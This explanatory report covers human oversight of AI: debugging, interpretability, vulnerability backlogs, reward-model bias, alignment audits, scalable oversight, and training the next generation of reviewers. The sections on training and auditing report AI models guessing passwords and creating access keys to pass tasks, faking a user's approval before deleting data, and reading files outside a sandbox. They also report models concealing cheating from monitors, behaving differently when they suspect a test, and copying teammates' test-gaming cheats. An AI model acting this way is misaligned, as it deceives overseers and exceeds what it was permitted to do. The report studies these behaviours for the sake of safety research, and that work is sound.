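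This was an ordinary programming error of the kind any software can have. It still got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed over a week to confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Weeks of testing had revealed no problem. Engineers then removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

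The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and its internal tests didn't reproduce the faults at first. Even a drop in an agent's success rate from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 attempts with each version to detect, by the formula above. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible.

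Anthropic said it would have more employees use the public version, run a broad set of tests on each model whenever the instructions change, and introduce risky changes gradually. It also tried its AI code reviewer on the changes that had caused the session bug. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but it is only one bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the test doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in daily use.

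### Reading a model's internal activity

In all of this debugging, the engineer changes the model's input and observes its output. Interpretability researchers try to look inside the model by studying its activations, the numbers it computes as it works.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully explaining how AI models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) explains that the team now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written reasoning may not reveal. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith reports that Google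 DeepMind's team described a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the new tools, which translates activations into ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

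Anthropic used the tool while examining Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so. A debugger could not have learned this from the transcript. The finding matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

The descriptions can still mislead, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward a truthful explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitoring methods that inspect activations directly has become more urgent. A debugger should treat a description as a lead, then change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes.

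Most deployers cannot use these tools on a model they rent, because the developer doesn't give them access to its activations. The insurer didn't need them, since the search results explained the failure. The tools are more useful when the inputs and records look normal but the model still does something it shouldn't.

### When finding faults outruns fixing them

AI can make faults much easier to find, but somebody still has to confirm and repair them. The clearest figures come from ordinary software. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find security flaws. The company keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source programs, many of which are maintained by volunteers.

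The security firm VulnCheck examined the ledger in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the firm counted 5,276 entries after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings. Only 217 were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been sent to the maintainers, and 193 had not yet been sent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total findings had grown by nearly 12,000 since early September, while the number marked as fixed had grown by 15.

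The figure of 217 probably understates the number of repairs. Anthropic (2026) states on its dashboard that maintainers have released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it has reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may account for its harsh tone.

Even on Anthropic's figures, the backlog has grown quickly. In May, the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November, the share fixed had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of those reports were recent, and repairs take time, so the final share fixed should be higher.

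Confirming suspected flaws is also slow. Outside security firms reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate what its models find. The company has since sent many findings straight to maintainers, including some who asked to receive them unchecked.

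This moves the checking to people who may have even less time for it. The security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. But when the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic, he rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. The figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's percentage covers only findings that the firms reviewed and includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that a maintainer would not bother to fix. Curl is also only one project, but it shows how much work a long list of plausible faults can create. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports that curl's lead developer has seen the rate of security reports double in a year.

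The insurer could create the same problem by hiring more reviewers without hiring more debuggers. If reviewers identify five new causes of failure a week and debuggers can repair three, the company will have about 100 unrepaired causes after a year. It would then have to choose which to repair first. The number of reports would be a poor basis for that choice, because 40 wrongly refused house-fire claims are more urgent than 400 badly worded requests for a photograph.

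## How this work relates to AI alignment

When the insurer's debugger repairs the search tool, the agent stops applying the old policy wording, but the model behind the agent stays the same. Alignment is mostly about whether that model pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Oversight workers contribute by supplying judgments that developers use to train models and by looking for signs that the training has gone wrong.

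### How human judgments enter training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then trains the AI model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model can score millions of answers that no person reads, an annotator's judgment can affect far more outputs than a reviewer's correction does.

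If answer A has the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, the reward model usually takes the chance that a person prefers B to be:

1 / (1 + eᵃ⁻ᵇ)

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Suppose a developer is training a model to draft insurance claim letters. Letter A correctly refers an ambiguous claim to a specialist. Letter B refuses the claim and confidently quotes a clause that doesn't apply. Annotators who don't open the insurance policy choose B 70% of the time because it looks more complete. To predict that rate, the reward model has to score B higher than A by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

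Training then favours B, subject to a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. If β is the strength of the penalty, the fully trained model's odds of writing B instead of A are:

new odds = old odds × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

Suppose the model wrote B in 10% of these cases before training (odds of 1 to 9), and β is 0.2. Because of the annotators' bias, training multiplies the odds by about 69, so the model now makes this error in 88% of cases.

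Careless slips do much less damage. If annotators read the policy and chose A 70% of the time and B by mistake the other 30%, the model would, by the same calculation, write B in about one of every 620 letters. Hiring more annotators averages out these slips, but not a mistake they all tend to make.

The insurer would have this problem if it trained its agent on its reviewers' decisions. Most of their rejections are false alarms, so most of the drafts marked as bad would be sound. For instance, if reviewers were particularly suspicious of short letters, the agent would learn to write long ones.

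Developers also train models on tasks scored by software, where the human mistake can be in the task itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's pre-release tests of the model, describes one case. Some training tasks had the model operate a computer that opened on a login screen, without giving it a password. The scoring favoured attempts in which the model guessed common passwords such as "admin123" or created new access keys. When Anthropic then gave the model different tasks with the same obstacle, it tried to guess the login details every time. The company's other released models did the same, so this round of training may not be the only cause.

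Staff discovered the problem by reading transcripts. Anthropic then audited all of its computer-use tasks and found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible. Its earlier checks had missed this partly because testers had tried the tasks on older, less capable models, which couldn't find some of the cheats. Anthropic had also improved the checks without rerunning them on its older tasks.

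### Annotators, auditors and researchers

Anthropic hires annotators through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour from models. Annotators can do this work well without knowing how the developer will use their judgments.

Auditors look for unwanted behaviour or hidden aims. A model with a hidden aim might give excellent answers whenever it expected someone to grade them, so annotators' scores would not reveal the aim. Auditors need other evidence, such as what the model does when it seems to be unobserved, what it writes in its private reasoning, and what interpretability tools detect in its internal activity. Developers' own staff do much of this work, so many auditors aren't independent.

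Researchers devise the methods that annotators and auditors use. In the password case, an annotator might mark down a transcript in which the model guesses a login. An auditor would ask whether the model does the same elsewhere and why it learned to. A researcher would look for a way to find tasks that lead to this behavior before training starts. Anthropic has made some progress on this by giving weaker models much more computing time, which lets them find more of the cheats that stronger models later discover.

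Few people do alignment research. A count from September 2025 lists 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff. Another 45 organisations, with about 490 staff, work on policy, governance and advocacy. Together they have roughly 1,100 staff, compared with an estimated 400 in 2022. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would reach around 750 or 800 by the end of 2026.

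The count is probably too low for technical work. It leaves out many academics and company researchers whose employers don't describe themselves as safety organisations, and it lists only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI. The policy figure probably includes people at broad institutes who mostly study other subjects. But even if the true technical figure were several times higher, the field would be small. The insurer alone would need about 118 reviewers to read all of its agent's drafts, equal to nearly a fifth of the technical researchers in the count.

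### How Anthropic assessed one model

Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, shows how a small group of experts can examine a model that produces far more text than they can read. The experts looked for lying, cheating on tasks, attempts to leave closed test environments, and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. The work took them many person-days, and AI models did most of the reading.

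| Part of the assessment | What people did | What AI models did |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Reviewed hundreds by hand | Reviewed many more and flagged suspicious ones |
| Testing behaviour | Designed the tests and interpreted the results | Played the other parts in simulated situations and scored the model's behaviour |
| Checking the training | Noticed that some tasks rewarded password guessing | Screened training attempts for cheating, lying and misuse of login details |
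| Reviewing the report | Wrote it and responded to criticism | Compared a draft with the company's internal discussions |

The simulated tests use one model as an investigator and another as a judge. The investigator can invent the user's messages and the results of the tested model's actions, then rewind and try another approach. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions for each model it tests, using about 1,150 scenarios written by people.

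AI screening is most useful for rare behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read samples from every stage of Mythos 5.1's training and found successful cheating in about 0.06% of attempts at a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. A person would have to read about 1,700 transcripts, on average, to find one such case. Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use also caught Mythos 5.1 getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it made up a quotation from the user.

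These methods still missed some problems. A company testing the model for Anthropic noticed that, in one of thousands of trials, the model had read files outside its closed environment. Anthropic's own evaluations had not caught this or the more serious cybersecurity incidents that became public earlier in the year. Anthropic acknowledges that its simulated tests include few very long tasks and few situations where several agents work together.

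Using Claude models to judge a Claude model is another weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier assessment, points out that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, which is some direct evidence of bias. Human experts should therefore regrade a random sample of the judge's scores.

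More reading won't solve the problem of models recognising tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the assessment of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's simulated test transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, an AI judge concluded from its internal activity that awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results are too favourable, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

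Someone then has to use all of this to judge the risk. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from the newer model is still low. But he calls such assessments "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data without saying what result would change its conclusion.

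### Using AI to help people judge

Most annotators can compare two claim letters, but few could say which of two designs for a new drug is better. Scalable oversight is a family of methods in which AI helps people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. If the methods succeed, developers can keep training models on human judgments once the models' work is too difficult for people to assess unaided.

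*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes an early experiment in which people answered exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. Those who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than people without it.

In debate, a more elaborate method, two AI advisers argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who is right. The hope is that a false argument is harder to sustain when an opponent can point out its flaws. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, tested this with factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The human judges either held mainstream views on these subjects or were sceptical of those views. Some judged claims after hearing a debate and others after talking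 to a single AI adviser.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that debate improved judges' accuracy by 10% overall compared with a single adviser. The gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream views but only 4.7% for sceptics, who had the most to correct. Even though people can look up the answers to these questions, AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

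*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers tested simple ways to help people judge a system that those people knew was usually, but not always, right, and found no overall advantage for any of them. In the main experiment, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A reanalysis in the paper also suggests that earlier successes depended partly on people having knowledge that the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The researchers didn't test multi-round debates, and they caution that their results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

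They do suggest a demanding standard, that any method should beat simply accepting the model's answer. The insurer's reviewers would fail it. Since 98% of drafts are sound, approving every draft would be right 98% of the time. The reviewers miss 60 faulty drafts and wrongly reject 490 sound ones, so they are right only 94.5% of the time. They may still be worth employing, because a wrongful refusal can do far more harm than a false alarm. But as a system becomes more accurate, people will find it harder to improve on its answers.

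The kind of help an AI gives people matters a good deal. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* discusses a fact-checking experiment in which simply showing people a model's output often didn't help. People relied too much on an assistant that displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence.

Debate may also be more elaborate than necessary. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports that, in tests with code and logic problems, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. The critic has to be better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge has to check the criticism rather than trust it. For the insurer, this could mean a second AI model that adds one specific objection to a draft, such as "the plumber's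 report describes a burst pipe, but this clause covers gradual leaks". The reviewer could then check the objection against the report.

### Whether correcting outputs aligns a system

Rewriting an AI agent's wrongful refusal helps the customer who received it, but it changes the agent's later behaviour only if someone uses the correction to fix the system or train the model.

Training on corrections rewards whatever reviewers accept. An agent can get more drafts accepted by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Since the insurer's reviewers miss most misread clauses, training will discourage misreadings much less than ordinary faults. Penalties can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that penalised models when a monitor detected cheating in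 their written reasoning. Under strong training, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

Vaid's own study, published in November, covers 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that had already finished training. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Its instructions forbade it to get round the tests and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer it expected.

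Few agents cheated when they worked alone. This changed when they could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
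| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments with different set-ups, all using one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Agents cheated much less after seeing a rejected cheat than an accepted one, but still about five times as often as agents working alone. In experiments where cheats were labelled automatically, most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected.

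One explanation Vaid offers is that an "accepted" label works as permission. Some agents cited the label in their reasoning. Telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests seems to have a similar effect. Of 68 lone agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and weren't told this. Vaid's other explanation is that a cheat in the record shows other agents a method that works, even if the cheat was rejected. If the insurer's agents can read past drafts, the insurer should probably hide the rejected ones. Vaid recommends testing whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread.

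The habit could carry over to new work. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. The models' weights never changed during the study, so the difference came from what was in each agent's context. Restarting an agent may therefore remove a bad influence that correcting its output would leave in place.

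Early warnings worked better than rejections. In another experiment, one teammate's unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A chat message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, though, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents where each could see six neighbours' work, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

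Agents in these experiments could not pass the faulty test honestly, which must have made cheating more tempting than it would be in most office work. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on the same model. So the percentages shouldn't apply directly to the insurer, but the study shows that a model that behaves well alone can behave badly in a group.

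One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. If so, a developer's training can prevent behaviour that a reviewer can only reduce afterwards. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

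### Disagreements about supervision

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat alignment as continuing maintenance instead of something a developer specifies once. In their economic model, a given amount of human oversight can keep systems aligned only up to a certain point. As the gap grows between what agents can do and what people can feasibly check, systems drift away from what people intend unless institutions make oversight more effective. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI produces false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots.

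This is a theory, and the paper's theoretical model doesn't show how fast such drift happens. An AI model's weights don't change while it is unused, but its surroundings do. The insurer issues new policy wording, the developer replaces the model, and agents begin to read each other's work. Anthropic's unchecked training tasks fit the maintenance view well, because they became a problem as models grew capable enough to exploit them. On this view, alignment needs staff for as long as the system is in use.

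Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that aligning the model can be the main way to keep AI safe. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a future in which people and organisations keep control of advanced AI without a technical breakthrough, and in which controlling AI takes up a growing share of people's jobs. Their doubt is reasonable because a model often lacks the information needed to determine whether an action is harmful. For example, if someone asks which descriptions of storm damage usually lead to payment, the model can't distinguish a trainee claims handler from a fraudster, but the insurer can because it knows who is logged in.

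Some failures have nothing to do with a model's aims, so better alignment would not prevent them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Someone who knew how hospitals work might have spotted the mistake.

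Other researchers think supervision will fail once AI systems far surpass the people supervising them. Two prominent advocates of this view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that training on visible behaviour doesn't reliably give a system the aims its developers want. They say a sufficiently capable system could behave well until it no longer needed to, and people might then have no second chance to correct it. If they are right, hiring more reviewers would do little good, and better audits would help mainly by giving people grounds to stop development in time.

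Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise because they consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent, and they expect AI to spread through important work slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Evidence from current models doesn't settle the matter. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection, which supports the pessimists' concern about ability. But Anthropic's monitoring found no sign that the model was pursuing long-term deception of its own, and the rule-breaking it did find was aimed at finishing the user's task.

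Human oversight of AI systems depends largely on whether checking work stays easier than producing it. A person can confirm that a combination opens a safe without knowing how to crack one, and software can check a mathematical proof that its users could not have written. In such cases, supervisors don't need to match the system's ability. Oversight is much weaker when results take years to appear, as with a long-term investment plan, or when the only people who could judge the work learned the subject from the system itself.

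## Skills and training

The insurer relies on senior handlers who learned their trade before it began using the AI agent. It has to work out what else they need to know and where to find their replacements.

### What each role needs

| Role | Skills it needs most | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Knowledge of the field, the habit of seeking disproof, basic statistics | Knows that 300 clean tests still allow a failure rate of 1% |
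| Output reviewer | Knowledge of the field, familiarity with how the agent fails, clear writing | Checks the year of the policy wording and records a reason that a debugger can use |
| Live supervisor | Familiarity with how the system fails, willingness to stop it | Halts refusals when they double within an hour, before anyone knows why |
| Debugger | Programming, the habit of seeking disproof, basic statistics | Tries to show that the suspected cause is the wrong one |
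| Annotator | Knowledge of the field, patience | Reads the policy before choosing the more confident letter |
| Auditor | Basic statistics, clear writing, willingness to report bad news | Draws her own sample of claims instead of accepting the manager's |
| Alignment researcher | Experimental design, machine learning, statistics | Tests whether the underlying model behaves differently when it suspects a test |

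All of this is plausible, but only some of it has evidence behind it, and knowledge of the field has the most. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people missed most of the errors that required understanding the accounting rules. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, breaks down the results of the mammogram experiment by experience. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones, although the two groups did about equally well when it was right. The supposed AI system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real one would be, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the size of the drop in accuracy.

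A reviewer's knowledge has to fit the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* includes two studies that found automation bias in experts doing tasks that weren't part of their work. An insurer should therefore want house-fire claims reviewed by someone who has decided such claims, not just someone with a long career in insurance.

The evidence for teaching people how AI fails is weaker. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI that urges training to reduce automation bias. But Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI, received suggestions from an AI model. Those whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the model's ordinary suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so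 the course may have helped somewhat, but it didn't stop the errors from affecting the doctors' reasoning.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning it more closely matched how much trust the advice deserved. Their training may explain the difference, since they learn about AI and military decisions at West Point, but they have also chosen a career in which misplaced trust can kill people, and the task came from their own field. The researchers say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

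The evidence for making a habit of seeking disproof is mixed. In the emissions experiment, sceptical people caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Sánchez reports that attempts to train doctors out of biased thinking have had inconsistent results, partly because gaps in knowledge cause about as many diagnostic failures as biases do. He also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Reviewers probably need to be as careful with a confident colleague as with the agent.

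People's early experiences with a system also strongly shape how they use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones. It would be sensible to give a new reviewer several faulty drafts on her first day, so that she doesn't come to assume the agent is always right.

The argument for teaching statistics is that some failures can't be seen in individual cases. According to Sánchez, the sepsis tool that missed two-thirds of cases also gave false alarms about 88% of the time. A doctor who saw one alert at a time could not have worked out either figure, and researchers had to examine 38,455 hospital stays to do so. This is a good reason to employ someone who can calculate an error rate, but it isn't evidence that a statistics course helps anyone read a single claim file.

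The case that oversight workers need to write clearly and be willing to stop a system rests mostly on common sense. Willingness to overrule a machine can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

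*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional programmers, concludes that people can learn to work well with AI but don't reliably pick up the skill through seniority. Even the insurer's best claims handlers may therefore need training in reviewing an AI agent's work.

### Learning to judge by doing

People usually learn to judge work by producing it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of trainee doctors who learned to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The trainees improved after about 140 supervised procedures, and needed an estimated 325 for adequate detection in male patients and 539 in female patients.

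Catalini and colleagues use the term "missing junior loop" for what happens when AI takes over the routine work that gives beginners practice. Companies assign this work because it needs doing, and some beginners become experts by doing it. Once an AI agent does it for less, each company saves money by hiring fewer beginners, and the profession later runs short of people who can check the agent's work.

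In their model, a person's expertise changes each year by:

δ × E^γ × (W + σS)^(1 − γ) − d × current expertise

Here E is time spent on formal study, W on real work and S on simulated practice. The fidelity σ, from 0 to 1, is how much an hour of simulated practice is worth compared with an hour of real work. The weight γ is the importance of theory, δ sets the speed of learning, and d is the rate at which expertise fades.

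The effects of study and practice multiply, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that in claims handling the exponent on study, γ, is 0.3 and the exponent on practice is 0.7. If an AI agent takes over 80% of a beginner's practice, she learns at 0.2^0.7, or about 32%, of her old rate. To make up the difference through study alone, she would need to study about 43 times as much. If she instead spends the lost hours on simulated claims that are half as useful as real ones, she learns at about 70% of her old rate.

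The numbers are invented, and the formula is an assumption about how people learn. The formula also leaves out Catalini and colleagues' point that a beginner working beside an expert sees which facts the expert ignores. A trainee who only reads the agent's finished drafts won't see that.

In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, most participants said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, the developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, and instead asked mostly about project conventions, business rules and design. This saves the senior colleagues time but gives them fewer chances to notice what a beginner has misunderstood.

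Survey results are less negative. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of practitioners named loss of skill as a problem, and the same percentage said AI had brought them significant learning benefits. A developer can experience both if she learns a new programming language from an AI model but gets worse at finding her own bugs.

How people use AI help probably matters a good deal for the skills they develop. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for more AI help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was removed. People who struggle are more likely to ask, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. The researchers suggest encouraging people to make a first attempt before offering them help.

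A supervisor can't easily tell from finished work who is learning, because two programmers can produce equally good work with AI even if one uses it to practise more and the other to avoid practising. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The results suggest that tests without AI help to tell such programmers apart.

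### The codifier's curse

Experts face a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". Whenever a senior claims handler corrects a draft and records her reason, the insurer can use that example to train the agent. She is most valuable for unusual claims, but each one she resolves and explains can help the agent handle similar ones. Refusing to explain would do her little good, because another handler with similar knowledge could accept the payment for explaining instead. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person acts in their own interest and all of them end up worse off.

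Experts do write down what they know for AI systems. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, who described turning unwritten knowledge into the instructions and standards that guide AI's work. They were also learning new skills from AI, and 36.9% described doing work they couldn't do before. These findings fit the first half of the curse better than the second, in which the experts run out of things to do.

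The curse may also be weaker than it sounds for other reasons. Insurance policies change and fraudsters invent new stories, so unusual claims keep arriving. An expert's corrections are useful only if someone can learn from them, and most of the insurer's rejections are false alarms. Written knowledge can also help people. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* found that shared team conventions gave programmers another way to understand code they hadn't fully checked. The insurer could give its handlers' explanations to trainees as well as to the agent.

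### How slowly a shortage would appear

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, works out when a fall in junior hiring would reduce the number of senior people. If *a* is the share of seniors who leave each year, *m* the share of beginners who eventually become senior, and *L* the number of years this takes, then:

seniors next year = (1 − *a*) × seniors this year + *m* × beginners hired *L* years ago

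A permanent 30% cut in beginners therefore leads to 30% fewer seniors in the end, but the number doesn't change at all for the first *L* years. Gan's appendix counts time in years and tries lags of 6, 10 and 15. With 3.3% of seniors leaving each year, half of the fall arrives about 21 years after the lag ends:

ln 2 / −ln(1 − 0.033) ≈ 20.7

For a profession that starts with 100 senior claims handlers and has a ten-year lag, the model gives these numbers:

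| Years since hiring fell by 30% | Senior handlers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 15 | 95 |
| 20 | 91 |
| 30 | 85 |
| 50 | 78 |
| Eventually | 70 |

Companies could save on beginners for a decade before seeing any shortage, and by then they would need another decade to train replacements.

If 3.3% of senior people leave each year, they stay senior for about 30 years on average, which is reasonable for a profession but not for one employer. If 10% of the insurer's senior handlers left each year, half of the fall would happen within seven years of the end of the lag. The insurer could recruit from its rivals, but only while the rivals were still training people.

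The remaining seniors might also be less skilled. If there were 30% fewer of them and each could do 10% less checking at the same quality, total checking capacity would fall by 37%. Gan points out that the fall in numbers follows from any model in which beginners later become seniors, while the fall in skill also requires the assumption that people learn to judge work by producing it.

He calls the prediction untested. His data end in 2025, and even with a six-year lag, a fall in hiring that began in 2022 would not affect the number of seniors until about 2028. He also discusses economic models in which no shortage occurs because people acquire expertise separately from junior work. Automating routine problems could even make learning to handle the exceptions more worthwhile.

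### What German managers expect

The cohort model assumes that companies hire fewer beginners. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) studied when managers would do so, using an experiment with 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Each manager imagined needing more capacity for work that beginners usually do. About half, chosen at random, read that the tasks were standardised, such as maintaining data, while the others read that they required judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations.

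Managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner averaged 3.2 on a five-point scale for standardised tasks and was 0.54 points lower for complex ones. This is discouraging for training, because many people start with standardised tasks. The remaining junior jobs may require judgment that applicants have had little chance to develop.

Managers rated human oversight only 0.15 points more important for complex tasks than for standardised ones. The average for standardised tasks was already 4.32 out of 5, so there wasn't much room for a larger effect. Managers can also tell a researcher that oversight is important without having to act on it.

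Before reading about the tasks, most managers expected AI to have no effect on their hiring of beginners or experienced staff over the next two years. Among managers who needed beginners, 31.3% expected AI to reduce their hiring of them and 5.5% expected an increase. For experienced staff, 24.9% expected a decrease and 10.1% an increase. These answers contradict Rost and Stephany's prediction that AI would make firms want more experienced people.

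These answers are expectations, and a firm that plans to hire fewer beginners may hire only one fewer, so they don't show a cut as large as the 30% in the cohort example. Firms with falling revenue were also more likely to expect AI to reduce their junior hiring, so some managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

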